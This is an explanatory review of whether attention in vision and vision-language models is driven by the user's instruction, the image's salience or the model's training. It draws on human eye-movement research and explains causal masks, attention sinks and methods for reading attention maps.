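# Does a vision model's attention follow its instructions or the image?

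## Goal-driven and stimulus-driven attention in people and in vision models

Visual attention is the selection of some parts of a scene for fuller processing than the rest, and it depends on both the person's task and how the scene looks. The best-known evidence for the effect of task comes from Alfred Yarbus, a Soviet researcher who recorded eye movements with small suction caps on the eyes. As Tatler, Wade and colleagues (2010) recount in *Yarbus, eye movements, and vision*, he had one observer view the same painting seven times, for three minutes each, with a different instruction before each viewing. The painting, Ilya Repin's *The Unexpected Visitor*, shows a man walking in on a family that did not expect him. The instructions included simply looking, estimating the family's material circumstances, giving the people's ages, remembering their clothes, and judging how long the visitor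 had been away. *The intersection between the oculomotor and hippocampal memory systems*, a review of how memory guides the eyes, reports that the observer looked at the furnishings and wall hangings when asked about wealth and at the faces when asked about ages. Yarbus's explanation was that different parts of a picture hold different information, so where people look depends on what they are trying to find out.

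The famous result came from only one observer, which is weak evidence. Fačevicová, Vymazal and Popelka (2026), in *Advancing eye movement analysis through compositional modeling*, repeated the experiment with 144 people, who could look for as long as they liked. When asked how long the visitor had been away, people spent more than half their viewing time on the visitor. When they looked freely, they spent about a third of it on the background, which fills 56.5% of the canvas. Every participant did the seven tasks in the same order, but growing familiarity with the painting is unlikely to explain the differences, because familiarity only increases, while the share of viewing time spent on the furniture rose and fell repeatedly. That share fell to almost nothing for the question about ages, rose for the one about what the family had been doing, fell for the clothes, rose for the positions of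 people and objects, and fell again for the visitor's absence.

The same researchers also tried to infer each person's task from their gaze. A simple statistical classifier, given only the share of time each person spent looking at each of seven regions of the painting, identified the right task 51.7% of the time, compared with about 14% by guessing. It often mistook the clothes task for the ages task, which makes sense because people look at the figures in the painting for both. Gaze is evidence of where the information a viewer needs is, and different tasks can require information from the same place.

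These results concern goal-driven (top-down) attention, which selects parts of an image because they matter to the current task. Stimulus-driven (bottom-up) attention selects parts because of their own visual properties, such as contrast. *Computational models of attention* (Itti and Borji, 2015) says that stimulus-driven attention is rapid and works across the whole visual field at once, while goal-driven attention takes longer to deploy.

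Salience is how much a location stands out from its surroundings, whatever the task. The classic programs for computing it, as Itti and Borji describe them, first map how much each location differs from the area around it in simple features such as brightness, colour contrast and motion, at several scales. The program combines these maps into one saliency map, selects the highest peak as the next place to attend, and then suppresses that peak so that it can move on to the next highest. Another family of programs scores rarity instead, with the formula I(F) = −log p(F), where p(F) is the probability of a visual feature F. With logarithms to base 2, a colour that covers half of an image scores 1, and a colour that covers a hundredth of it scores about 6.6. The score depends on which images are used to estimate p. A green patch in a picture of a desert can score high when p is estimated from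 that picture, but low when p is estimated from a large collection of outdoor photographs, where green is common.

To check such predictions against people, researchers mark every point where viewers' eyes rested and blur the marks into a fixation map. Zelinsky, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Changing perspectives on goal-directed attention control*, show two very different fixation maps for the same photograph of a kitchen, one from people searching for a clock and the other from people searching for a microwave. A saliency map cannot match both, because it is the same whichever object people are looking for. People can attend to something without moving their eyes, but Zelinsky and colleagues point out that gaze and attention are highly correlated and that the difference between them becomes negligible outside the laboratory.

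Centre bias in fixation maps matters for every comparison between people and models. People tend to look at the middle of an image, partly because photographers put their subjects there, and some models have the same bias. A plain blob in the middle of the frame can therefore overlap well with human fixations while containing no information about the picture.

### The dispute over capture

Psychologists agree that goals and salience both affect attention, but they have argued for over thirty years about whether a goal can prevent a salient object from drawing attention. They call it capture when attention goes to an object that the person knows is irrelevant.

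Theeuwes (2010), in *Top–down and bottom–up control of visual selection*, argues that when people spread their attention across the visual field, the first sweep of selection is completely stimulus-driven, and goals take effect only later, through feedback in the brain. The main evidence is a task in which people look for a diamond among circles. They find it more slowly when one of the circles has a different colour from everything else, even though colour is irrelevant to the task. Theeuwes (2023), in *The Attentional Capture Debate*, stresses two further findings from the original work. Search took no longer with nine items than with five, which suggests that people took in the whole display at once. And an odd colour that stood out less than the diamond did not slow the search, so the effect depended on which item stood out more.

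Folk, Remington and Johnston (1992), in *Involuntary covert orienting is contingent on attentional control settings*, reached the opposite conclusion using a different method. They showed a cue shortly before the target, sometimes in the wrong place, and measured how much a misleading cue slowed people down. A cue that appeared abruptly slowed people who were looking for an abruptly appearing target, but not people who were looking for a target of a distinctive colour. Colour cues showed the reverse pattern, slowing people more when they were looking for colour targets than for abrupt ones. On their account, an object captures attention only if it has the kind of property that the task requires the person to look for.

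Each side can explain much of the other's data. *Signal suppression makes search less effortful* gives the standard objection to the diamond experiment, which is that a person looking for the odd shape out may be looking for anything odd, including an odd colour. The goal would then cause the capture. A defender of Theeuwes can reply to Folk and colleagues that their cue came before the target, so people had time to use their goal to redirect attention away from an irrelevant flash.

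Theeuwes has since narrowed the claim. If the target is hard to find, people search a small region at a time, and a salient object outside that region has no effect. If the target itself stands out, they attend to the whole display at once, and the most salient item draws their attention. Wang and Theeuwes tested this with letters that appeared briefly inside the items. With four varied shapes, people reported fewer letters from the odd-coloured item than from the others, as if they were avoiding it. With ten items, they reported more from it than from the others. Siebold, van Zoest and Donk (2011) found in *Oculomotor Evidence for Top-Down Control following the Initial Saccade* that salience affected only first eye movements that began within about 250 milliseconds of the display's appearance.

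Researchers now disagree mostly about the conditions under which salient stimuli capture attention. Neither "salience captures attention" nor "goals prevent capture" is true of people in general, and it would be odd to expect a simpler answer for models.

### What the two-way split leaves out

Awh, Belopolsky and Theeuwes (2012), in *Top-down versus bottom-up attentional control*, argue that the dichotomy between goal-driven and stimulus-driven attention fails. In their central example, two objects are equally salient, but one has previously earned the viewer a reward. That object can capture attention even when the viewer's current goal is to look elsewhere. Neither salience nor the goal explains this, so they add a third source of priority, selection history, and combine all three in a single priority map.

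The evidence for this third source is good. *Trichotomy revisited* (Anderson, 2024) describes a 2011 experiment in which a formerly rewarded object was irrelevant and less salient than the target, yet still slowed the search, even though both goals and salience favoured the target. Such effects can last for months, and reward is not their only source. People also learn to favour places where targets have often appeared and to ignore colours that distractors have often had. Anderson rejects the three-way split too. In Anderson's view, goals and history are both forms of memory acting on attention, and salience prevails when memory competes too weakly.

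However many mechanisms of attention there are, evidence that something other than salience drew a person's attention does not show that the current task drew it, since past experience can also draw attention. The same inference fails for trained vision models, because their attention may reflect their training rather than their current instructions.

### Attention inside a vision model

Most current vision models start by cutting an image into square patches. They commonly divide an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14-by-14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels. The model converts the pixels of each patch into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and adds information about the patch's position. The result is a token, the unit that a transformer works on. A transformer is the neural-network design behind most current language and vision models. The vision encoder is the part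 of the model that turns the image into a set of vectors, one for each patch. It has a stack of layers, and each layer updates every patch's vector with information from the others, so the vector for a patch on the rim of a clock can come to reflect the whole clock.

A vision-language model takes images and text and produces text. It usually consists of a vision encoder joined to a language model by a small network, which converts the encoder's patch vectors into tokens the language model can use. The words of the instruction also become tokens, and the language model generates an answer from both sets of tokens.

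What engineers call attention is the step at which tokens exchange information. From each token the model computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors, by multiplying the token with three matrices whose entries training has fixed. It then computes

softmax(QK^T/√d)

where Q is the table of queries, K the table of keys, and d the number of entries in each query or key. A query describes the kind of content that is relevant to the token receiving information. A key describes the content available at a token that might supply it. The product QK^T contains one score for every such pair, and the score is high when query and key match. Scores tend to grow with the length of the vectors, and dividing by √d keeps them in a moderate range. Softmax then turns the scores for each receiving token into positive shares that add up to 1: scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These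 shares are the attention weights. The receiving token gets the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. A researcher who paints such weights over the image has made an attention map, a picture of how much weight each location has, though there are other ways to obtain one.

This is a weighted average, which need not be selection in the psychologist's sense. A person who looks at the clock loses fine detail at the microwave, because only the centre of the retina gives sharp vision. The encoder has all 196 patches at the same resolution throughout. It also has no single focus, since every token has its own row of weights, and a typical model computes many such tables in parallel in every layer. The weights in each row must add up to 1, so some tokens receive weight even when no patch is relevant. A large weight can also have almost no effect if the value it multiplies is close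 to zero. Attention can even be spread equally, with a weight of 1/196 on every patch, in which case it selects nothing.

Psychology also has no fixed standard of attention for judging the models. *No one knows what attention is* argues that grouping so many different findings under one word has failed. One way around this is to define attention by what a system achieves, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) do in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal for comparing AI systems with people. They list the ability to focus on goal-relevant information separately from the ability to respond to new stimuli and changes, and do not specify the mechanism. By that standard, a model could be excellent at ignoring distractions even if its attention maps looked nothing like a human fixation map.

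### Four influences on an attention map

Suppose someone gives a vision-language model a photograph of a kitchen and the question "What time is it?", and the attention map is bright over the clock. That weight could come from the question, the image, or the model's training. The model computes attention weights from queries and keys, which depend on both the tokens and learned matrices. The tokens carry the current image and, wherever words and patches mix, the current instruction. Training shaped the matrices before anyone asked the question.

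The model may weight the clock's patches because of the current instruction. But the clock might be the only red thing on a white wall, and then the image alone would be enough. The training data could also be responsible, if its photographs paired kitchens with clocks, or put the main object where this clock hangs, so often that the model weights such patches whatever the question. The cause could also be the training objective, the quantity that the developers trained the model to optimise. Training a model to match photographs with their captions can lead it to weight objects that captions mention, while training it to fill in missing patches of the same photographs may lead it to put its weight elsewhere.

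People easily confuse the instruction with the training objective because both can be called "the task". A user can change the instruction in a second, but changing the objective means retraining the model. A model trained to answer questions will probably respond to instructions better than most, but that doesn't tell us how far any particular question will shift its attention weights. People can just as easily confuse the statistics of the image with those of the training data. The red clock is unusual in this photograph, but clocks may be common in the training data. The nearest human counterpart to the training data is selection history, which also precedes the current task and can work against it.

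Any of these causes, alone or in combination, could produce a bright patch over the clock. One test is to ask the same model about the microwave in the same photograph, so that only the instruction changes. If the bright patch stays on the clock, the question about the time probably did not cause it.

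## Where an instruction can enter a vision model

Asking about the microwave instead of the clock can change an attention map only if the question is an input to the computation that produces the map. In most current models, the encoder finishes processing the image before the question enters. Other models take in the question earlier, so any claim about how instructions affect attention has to specify the kind of model and where in it the attention was measured.

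### Encoders that never receive the instruction

A standard vision encoder takes only an image as input. Developers usually train it separately and then attach it to a language model, and *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) describes this as still the dominant design. The encoder's attention weights depend only on the pixels and on matrices fixed during training. For the kitchen photograph, the weights are the same whether the user asks about the clock, asks about the microwave or asks nothing. A map of these weights can reflect salience or training, but it cannot be evidence of goal-driven attention, even if it neatly covers the object the user asked about.

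The same goes for encoders that learned from text. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, so language shaped its matrices, but its image encoder receives no words when it processes a new picture. Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Steerable Visual Representations*. They added one of five objects to each photograph, such as a fruit bowl to a kitchen. They then used an encoder's summary of one kitchen with a fruit bowl to look for another kitchen with a fruit bowl, which guessing would find 20% of the time. DINOv2, which learned from images alone, succeeded 43.7% of the time, because its summaries mostly reflected the kitchen. With CLIP, they also added the vector for the object's name to the vector for each finished image, and accuracy rose by only 0.02%. Adding the same vector to every image moves them all together, so it hardly changes which images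 are closest to each other.

### Why image tokens are the same under every question

A vision-language model combines words and image patches inside its language model. According to *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025), the input usually starts with a system prompt (standing text from the developer), followed by the image tokens and then the question. *RI-Prune* (2026) gives the same order for two widely used models, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision.

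The order matters because language models generate text one token at a time, and their developers train them to predict each token from the ones before it. To stop tokens from receiving information from later ones, developers add a causal mask M to the attention formula. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Understanding*, write it as

softmax((QK^T + M)/√d)

M_ij applies when token i receives information from token j. It is 0 when j ≤ i, which leaves the score unchanged, and −∞ when j > i. Softmax raises e to the power of each score before it computes the shares, and e^(−∞) is 0, so token i gives no weight to later tokens.

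Suppose the system prompt takes up tokens 1 to 20, the image takes up tokens 21 to 216, and the question starts at token 217. Now compare the clock question with the microwave question:

1. Before the first layer, tokens 1 to 216 are identical under both questions. The system prompt is the same text, and the image tokens come from an encoder that never received the question.
2. In the first layer, token 21 can receive information only from tokens 1 to 21, and token 216 only from tokens 1 to 216. The layer applies the same matrices to the same vectors, so their attention weights and outputs are identical too. The rest of the layer processes each token separately and brings in nothing from the question.
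3. The second layer therefore starts with identical vectors for tokens 1 to 216, and step 2 applies again. The same holds for every later layer.

So a question that follows the image cannot change the image tokens' vectors, keys or values, or the attention weights that patches give one another. The model can therefore compute the image's keys and values once and store them for all the text that follows, as Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) explain in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) tested this by taking a prompt with the question before the image and adding a second copy of the question after it. The image tokens' vectors had a cosine similarity of 1.000 with those from the original prompt, where 1 means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction.

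Any effect of the question must therefore come from how text tokens attend to image tokens. The question's tokens come after the image, so they can attend to all of it, and their attention queries depend on the question's words. The answer's tokens come after the question and can also attend to the image.

A toy image with two patches shows how this works. The clock patch has the key (2, 0) and the microwave patch has the key (0, 1). Suppose that the question about the time produces the query (1, 0), and the question about the microwave produces the query (0, 1). Multiplying query and key entry by entry, adding up the results and leaving out the division by √d gives these scores and weights:

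| Question | Scores (clock, microwave) | Attention weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What time is it? | (2, 0) | (0.88, 0.12) |
| Is the microwave on? | (0, 1) | (0.27, 0.73) |

The first weight, for example, is e²/(e² + e⁰) = 7.39/8.39 ≈ 0.88. Both rows have the same keys and values, so changing the query alone moved most of the weight from one patch to the other. In a real model, text tokens also receive some of the weight, which lowers both patches' weights but doesn't change the ratio between them.

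The image still influences the attention weights. The clock's key is twice as long as the microwave's, so a query that fits both equally, (1, 1), gives scores of 2 for the clock and 1 for the microwave, and weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. A text token's attention can therefore depend heavily on the question and still favour some patches for reasons unrelated to the question.

In a longer conversation, earlier questions about the same image come between the image and the current question. *Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026) traces their effect across 14 models. The earlier questions' tokens take in information from the image, and the current question uses those tokens to shift its attention towards its own target. The image tokens stay fixed, so this influence also passes through text.

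### Putting the question first or opening the mask

The simplest way to get an instruction to the image tokens is to put it before the image. Abhinandan and colleagues compared the image tokens' final vectors with those from the image alone. With the question after the image, the average similarity was 0.91, and the system prompt caused all of the difference. With the question before the image, the average fell to 0.86, and to 0.62 in the most affected patches. They also matched the vectors to their closest words. For a question about whether an adult was chasing a child, patches that had matched "boy" and "running" matched "ahead" and "chase" when the question came first.

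Liu and colleagues tested whether placing text before an image makes the image tokens better or worse for labelling regions of the picture. For photographs of motorways at night, a correct description of the setting raised the score from 63.4 to 68.2. A random sentence about croissants and tea gave 63.2 and a wrong description gave 62.1, so the gain depended on what the text said. Gains were much smaller elsewhere, about half a point for finding an object from a phrase or matching points between two pictures. The added text described the image or named an object in it, which may help more than a question does.

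Putting the question before the image improved the image tokens but made most models' answers less accurate. When Abhinandan and colleagues tried it, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B on NaturalBench, a set of deliberately tricky questions, fell from 35.1% to 27.0%. Three of the four other models also did worse, and one of them, LLaVA-1.5, answered "yes" to everything. One possible reason is that the token that produces the answer attended less to the question. In Qwen3-VL-8B, its peak attention weight on the question was 0.068, compared with 0.148 when the question came last. The causal mask may also contribute, because it prevents the tokens of a question that comes before the image from attending to the image, as Wang and colleagues point out.

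Repeating the question on both sides of the image brought NaturalBench accuracy back to 35.0%. On Winoground, which tests whether a model can tell apart captions with the same words in a different order, accuracy was 37.5%, compared with 31.8% when the question appeared only at the end. The first copy changes the image tokens, while the second can attend to the image and is close to the answer. Only Gemma-3-27B, whose language model lets patches attend to each other in both directions, did about equally well in either order. It was also the largest of the five models, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of its attention mask from that of its size.

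Wang and colleagues changed the mask. In their modality-mutual attention, the image still comes first, but M_ij is 0 whenever token i belongs to the image and token j to the question. Step 2 of the argument above then fails, because information from the question can reach the image patches in the first layer. The answer's tokens keep the ordinary causal mask. *SimVLM* (2021) had already allowed two-way attention across the image and the opening stretch of text during training.

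On CV-Bench 2D, a test of counting and spatial relations, opening the mask raised accuracy with all three language models tested, from 40.4% to 50.4%, from 45.2% to 57.8% and from 48.5% to 57.1%. Wang and colleagues also trained versions in which patches could attend to all other patches but not to the question, and these reached 47.2%, 54.4% and 53.9% respectively. By that comparison, about two thirds of the improvement came from letting patches attend to each other freely, and about a third from letting them attend to the question. Accuracy doesn't show where the patches' attention went. Opening the mask makes a goal-driven shift of attention among patches possible, but the model can no longer store one set of image keys and values and reuse it for a different question.

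### Steering the encoder itself

A few designs let the instruction act before the language model receives anything. *Top-Down Visual Attention from Analysis by Synthesis* (Shi, Darrell and Wang, 2023) presents AbSViT, a vision transformer that processes each image twice. It is based on a theory that the brain perceives an image h by looking for the explanation z that maximises p(h|z)p(z). The first factor is how probable the image would be if z were true, and the second is how probable z was beforehand. A goal acts through the second factor, so someone looking for a dog gives more prior weight to explanations that contain one.

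In AbSViT, the first pass is an ordinary one without any instruction. The model then compares each output token with a vector that represents the instruction, and multiplies the token by α times their cosine similarity. Negative similarities count as 0, and α sets the strength of the signal. Tokens that resemble the instruction survive, while the others shrink towards zero. The model sends the result back to every layer and runs the image through again, this time computing

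softmax(QK^T/√d)(V + T)

where T is the feedback. The feedback goes into the values and leaves the layer's queries and keys alone. In the first layer, the attention weights are therefore the same as before, although the output now contains more of what the instruction favours. Later layers compute their queries and keys from that altered output, so their weights can change.

Shi and colleagues replaced the usual encoder in a larger system with AbSViT. Accuracy on a standard set of questions about photographs rose from 67.89% to 68.72%, and the share of captions for which the system's first choice of photograph was right rose from 42.40% to 45.28%. Two simpler versions produced almost none of this gain. One weighted the output tokens by the instruction but did not feed them back, and the other fed them back without weighting them, so the improvement seems to need both steps. The second pass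 more than doubles the encoder's computation.

With α at 1, AbSViT highlighted both animals in a picture of a bird and a dog, even when instructed to find the bird. Shi and colleagues had to raise α to 10 to make it clearly favor the bird. They blame the weak steering on the training data and objective. They had trained the model to name the object in photographs that mostly contain just one, so it had little need to learn to use an instruction to choose between objects.

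SteerViT, proposed by Ruthardt and colleagues, brings in the text during a single pass. They kept all of DINOv2's matrices fixed and added a cross-attention layer to every other block of the encoder. Cross-attention uses the usual attention formula, but the queries come from the patches while the keys and values come from the words of the prompt, so each patch takes in a weighted mixture of the words. The encoder multiplies that mixture by tanh(α) before adding it to the patch, where α is a number learned separately for each layer. Because α starts at 0 and tanh(0) is 0, the model initially behaves exactly like DINOv2, and training increases the text's influence only as far as that helps with the task. The task was to mark the patches belonging to whatever a phrase described, which is impossible without using the phrase.

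On the test with added objects, SteerViT reached 96.0% accuracy, compared with 43.7% for DINOv2. When Ruthardt and colleagues gave SteerViT the name of the wrong object, its accuracy fell by 48.3 percentage points, close to DINOv2's level. They also measured attention directly, using 363 mosaics of four photographs each. They scored how well the weights from the encoder's summary token to the patches in the last layer picked out the named object. A score of 100% means that every part of the object ranked above everything else. DINOv2 scored 14.3% and SteerViT 50.2%. SteerViT computes these weights with DINOv2's original matrices, so the shift came from how the text had changed the tokens before they reached those matrices.

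High accuracy alone does not show that the text affected attention inside the encoder. When Ruthardt and colleagues added the text only after the encoder's last layer, where it cannot affect that attention, accuracy on the same test was still 93.3%. Adding the text early made much more difference when the task was to recognise one particular mug or shoe among similar ones. The score on that task was 58.1% with early text and 36.6% with text added after the last layer.

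Other steered encoders feed in the instruction differently. *iGVLM* (2026) uses a summary of the instruction to adjust how every layer of a fixed CLIP encoder rescales its tokens. *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025) reports average gains across nine benchmarks of 1.5 points for a one-billion-parameter model and 1.3 points for a three-billion-parameter model, with gains of up to 6 points on tasks such as reading documents. The small averages suggest that an ordinary encoder keeps enough detail for most benchmark questions, and that early steering matters mainly when the answer depends on a small detail in the image.

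### Which layers select, and through which tokens

In the common design, where the question comes after the image and the mask is causal, text tokens could select image tokens in any layer. *VisiPruner* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that in LLaVA-1.5 7B, which has 32 layers, they do so mainly in the middle layers. In the shallow layers, the same patches received the most attention whether the question was about the colour of a dog or the presence of a scooter. Blocking attention to the top tenth of patches in the first two layers left accuracy at 62.0% on GQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs. These patches behave as attention sinks, which are tokens that receive high weight regardless of the question and carry little relevant content.

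In layers 9 to 15, blocking the most attended tenth of image tokens lowered accuracy from 61.95% to 54.09%, while blocking the least attended tenth had almost no effect. When Fan and colleagues removed every image token from layer 26 onwards, accuracy was still 61.91%. By then, the text tokens already contained the image information needed to answer.

The drop in the middle layers shows that the model was using the patches it weighted most. It doesn't show that the instruction determined which patches those were, because questions are often about salient objects, and blocking those would hurt as well. To show the instruction's influence, Fan and colleagues rely on plots of the most influential patches, which lay in regions relevant to the instruction. The contrast between layers also means that an attention map from layer 2 could suggest that a model ignores its instructions when a map from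 layer 12 of the same model would show the opposite.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Anchor*, traced how information reaches the answer. They gave models an image and a passage of text that supported different answers, along with an instruction about which to follow. They then cut particular attention pathways by setting the scores to −∞, as the causal mask does. Cutting the pathway from the image to the answer's tokens had little effect, but cutting the one from the image to the instruction's tokens did the most damage. The models gather visual information in the instruction's tokens, and the answer then draws on those tokens.

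The instruction's position next to the answer does not explain this, because the prompts also contained words about format, such as a request for a one-word answer, in much the same place, and cutting the pathway from the image to those words had little effect. Abhinandan and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen3-VL-8B. When the question came after the image, stopping the answer token from attending to the image did not change accuracy, while stopping it from attending to the question lowered it by 5.6 points.

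Zhang and colleagues also found that shallow layers passed on evidence from the image and the passage about equally, and only deeper layers favoured the source named in the instruction. Fan and colleagues, working with a different model, found hardly any useful transfer from the image in shallow layers. The two groups disagree about whether visual information moves that early, but neither found that the instruction affects which information is passed on in those layers.

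Following an instruction about which source to use depends mostly on a small share of the model's attention heads, the parallel attention computations in each layer. Zhang and colleagues identified heads that favoured the named source. Blocking these heads, about 5% of the total, cut the rate at which the model followed instructions to use the text by around 60%. Blocking a slightly smaller set barely changed the model's scores on general tests of vision and language. Strengthening the heads made the model follow the instruction in up to about 60% of the cases where it had previously failed. But these experiments tested the choice between an image and a passage of text, and different heads may be involved in choosing between a clock and a microwave within one image.

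## How attention is read out of a model and compared with gaze

A language model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer computes 1,024 tables of attention weights for a single question. To get one map of the image, a researcher has to choose or combine some of these tables, or instead infer from the model's answers which parts of the image matter. Different choices can give very different maps for the same model, image and question.

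### Raw weights, averages and rollout

The simplest readout takes the weights that one text token gives to the image tokens and plots them over the image patches. It measures what share of that token's new information comes from each patch, in one head of one layer. Many researchers use the token that produces the first word of the answer, but *Instruction Anchor* found that models gather visual information mainly in the instruction's tokens, so a map taken from the answer can miss the main route that visual information takes. Raw weights also produce a map even when the image is blank, because they always add up to 1.

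Averaging over heads avoids having to pick one, but it dilutes the heads that attend selectively. If one head in 32 gives the clock a weight of 0.9 and each of the others gives it 0.005, the average is 0.033. Choosing a single head gives a clearer map but requires a selection rule. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule that doesn't depend on where the right answer is. It drops heads that put less than a fifth of their attention weight on the image, then keeps those that put most of their image attention on tokens other than attention sinks.

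The choice of layer matters just as much. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that the first layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B spread its attention almost evenly over the image. Layers 6 to 11 gave the image little attention and showed no clear pattern, while layers 16 to 26 concentrated on the region that held the answer.

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, tries to follow information through all the layers. It averages the heads of each layer into one matrix A and mixes that with the identity matrix I, because each token also carries its own earlier vector forward. It then multiplies the layers together:

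R = Ã_L × … × Ã_2 × Ã_1, where Ã = ½A + ½I

Suppose the answer's token gives a question token a weight of 0.6 in layer 2, and that question token gives the clock a weight of 0.5 in layer 1. Rollout halves both weights, so this route from the clock to the answer counts for 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075, and it adds up all such routes. It can therefore pick up information that passes through the question, which raw weights miss. But it leaves out the values that the weights multiply. With a causal mask, repeated multiplication also moves weight towards the earliest tokens, whatever they contain.

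### Attention sinks

Attention sinks distort all of these maps. Kang and colleagues found that some patches, mostly in the background, received high weight whether the word being processed was "knife" or "cup". In LLaVA-1.5-7B, these patches had huge values in the same two entries of their vectors as the marker that opens the text, which is a well-known sink in language models. Kang and colleagues count a token as a sink if the larger of those two entries is at least 20 times the root mean square of the whole vector. Performance barely changed when they stopped text tokens from attending to the visual sinks, but it fell substantially when they blocked the same number of randomly chosen image tokens.

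Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, measured sinks in ten more recent models. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the object in question and received at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention on the image were spread evenly. In seven of the models, sinks received between about a quarter and four fifths of the attention on the image in the layer where they were strongest. The sinks' keys pointed in almost the same direction as the key of the main sink in the text. When the researchers gave that key to eight random image tokens, those tokens received 91% to 97% of the attention on the image.

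They then edited the sinks' keys to remove this pull. In four models, the freed attention went back to the text sink, and accuracy changed by at most three percentage points. The attention maps changed far more. Before the edit, the most attended image token was never on the object in question, but afterwards it was on the object in 16% to 72% of images, depending on the model. The object received no more attention than before, but in those images the sinks no longer received more than it did.

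Deleting sinks can be harmful. In most layers of the Gemma-4 models, tokens can attend only to others nearby, so the question's tokens cannot attend to the text sink, and some image tokens act as sinks instead. Those image tokens carry values of ordinary size, and editing them changed the model's output. In *To Sink or Not to Sink*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) traced some of the sinks in LLaVA-1.5 to its vision encoder and found that they hold a coarse summary of the image. Giving the language model only these tokens worked well for questions about the whole scene, while removing them helped with questions about details. If a question about the scene draws attention to such a token, the instruction has affected the model's attention, but the bright patch on the map does not show where the relevant part of the image is.

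*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) disputes the link with the encoder, reporting that the language model makes little use of the encoder's sinks and forms its own from tokens that are nearly identical across images. The attention weight on these tokens must therefore come from training rather than from the instruction or the image.

The table gives an invented example of how a sink can hide the effect of an instruction. It lists the attention weights on five patches of the kitchen photograph under two questions and under a generic request to describe the picture. The last column divides the weight under the first question by the weight under the generic request.

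| Patch | "What time is it?" | "Is the microwave on?" | Generic request | Clock question ÷ generic request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bare wall (sink) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.0 |
| Clock | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| Microwave | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Table | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Floor | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.8 |

When the question changes, the attention on the clock falls to a fifth, but both maps would look like one bright spot on the wall. An attention sink can also make an instruction seem effective when it isn't. If someone asked this model what colour the wall was, the map would be bright in the right place, but it is bright there for every other question too.

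### Relative attention and the cropping test

The last column of the table is a simple case of relative attention, which Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, introduced to reduce the influence of sinks. For an image x and a question q, they compute

A_rel(x, q) = A(x, q) / A(x, q′)

where A is the attention from the first answer token to each part of the image, averaged over heads, and q′ is always the instruction "Write a general description of the image." The division is done patch by patch. A sink that takes the same weight under both instructions gets a value of 1, and so does a salient object that attracts the same attention either way.

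Relative attention is therefore useful for testing whether an instruction changed anything, but it cannot show how much attention is stimulus-driven, because it divides that part out. It can also exaggerate small changes. A patch whose weight rises from 0.0001 to 0.0004 scores 4, while one that rises from 0.1 to 0.2 scores only 2. The generic instruction is also a task and probably favours the main objects in a picture, so a question about a main object may seem to have less effect than it does.

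Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues used this measure to find out why models struggle with small details. On 4,370 questions about text in photographs from the TextVQA dataset, LLaVA-1.5 answered 50.65% correctly when the relevant text filled at least 5% of the image, but 39.38% when it filled less than 0.5%. The model might have failed to find the small text, or found it and failed to read it. To tell these apart, the researchers added up the relative attention inside the box around the text and divided it by the average for all boxes of the same size. This ratio was above 1 in most layers of all four models tested and about as high for wrong answers as for right ones, so the models often attended to the right place but still answered wrongly.

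The cropping test supports that reading. Adding a close-up of the correct region to the input raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the smallest text from 39.38% to 69.95%. When relative attention chose the close-up, without the model being told where the text was, accuracy on the whole set rose from 47.80% to 55.17%. Close-ups chosen with CLIP reached only 48.55%, so a close-up of any plausible region would not have done as well. On V*, a test of small details in large photographs, relative attention raised accuracy from 42.41% to 62.30%, though most of that gain depended on computing the map separately for blocks of the image.

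Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with different questions and several model families. Deeper layers gave more attention to the relevant region than to the rest of the image, even when the answer was wrong. But in *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) found that a small model, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, attended more to an object in its middle layers when it went on to name the object correctly. The findings are compatible, because attention to the right place can be above average in wrong answers and higher still in right ones. The tasks also differ. A model can fail to read small text because the image is too coarse, however much attention it gives to the right patches.

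### Gradients, occlusion and pointing

A gradient measures how much an output would change if some quantity inside the model changed very slightly. In one of their maps, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to that weight, and set negative gradients to 0. A patch is then bright only if it receives attention and more attention would raise the answer's probability. With close-ups chosen this way, the model scored 56.06% on TextVQA, about the same as with those chosen by relative attention. But a gradient describes only tiny changes, so if the answer's probability is already close to 1, the gradient can be close to zero even for a patch that the answer depends on.

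The researchers also tried the gradient with respect to the pixels, which needs no attention weights. These maps were sometimes bright over featureless areas such as blue sky, so they suppressed everything that was not near an edge. This filter may be sensible for choosing close-ups, but it would be a bad choice for separating instruction-driven attention from stimulus-driven attention. It favours high-contrast places under every instruction, so some of what looks stimulus-driven in the map would come from the readout method.

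Occlusion doesn't require access to the model's internals. The researcher covers one part of the image with grey, asks the question again, and records how much the probability of the answer falls. An 8-by-8 grid takes 65 runs, one for the full image and one for each cell. The result shows which parts are necessary given everything else in view, so the method fails when information is redundant. If the model can get the answer from either of two clocks, covering one may change nothing, and the map will then show neither as important. The grey patch can also affect the answer. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, warn that masking can add information, since the shape of a mask can reveal what it hides.

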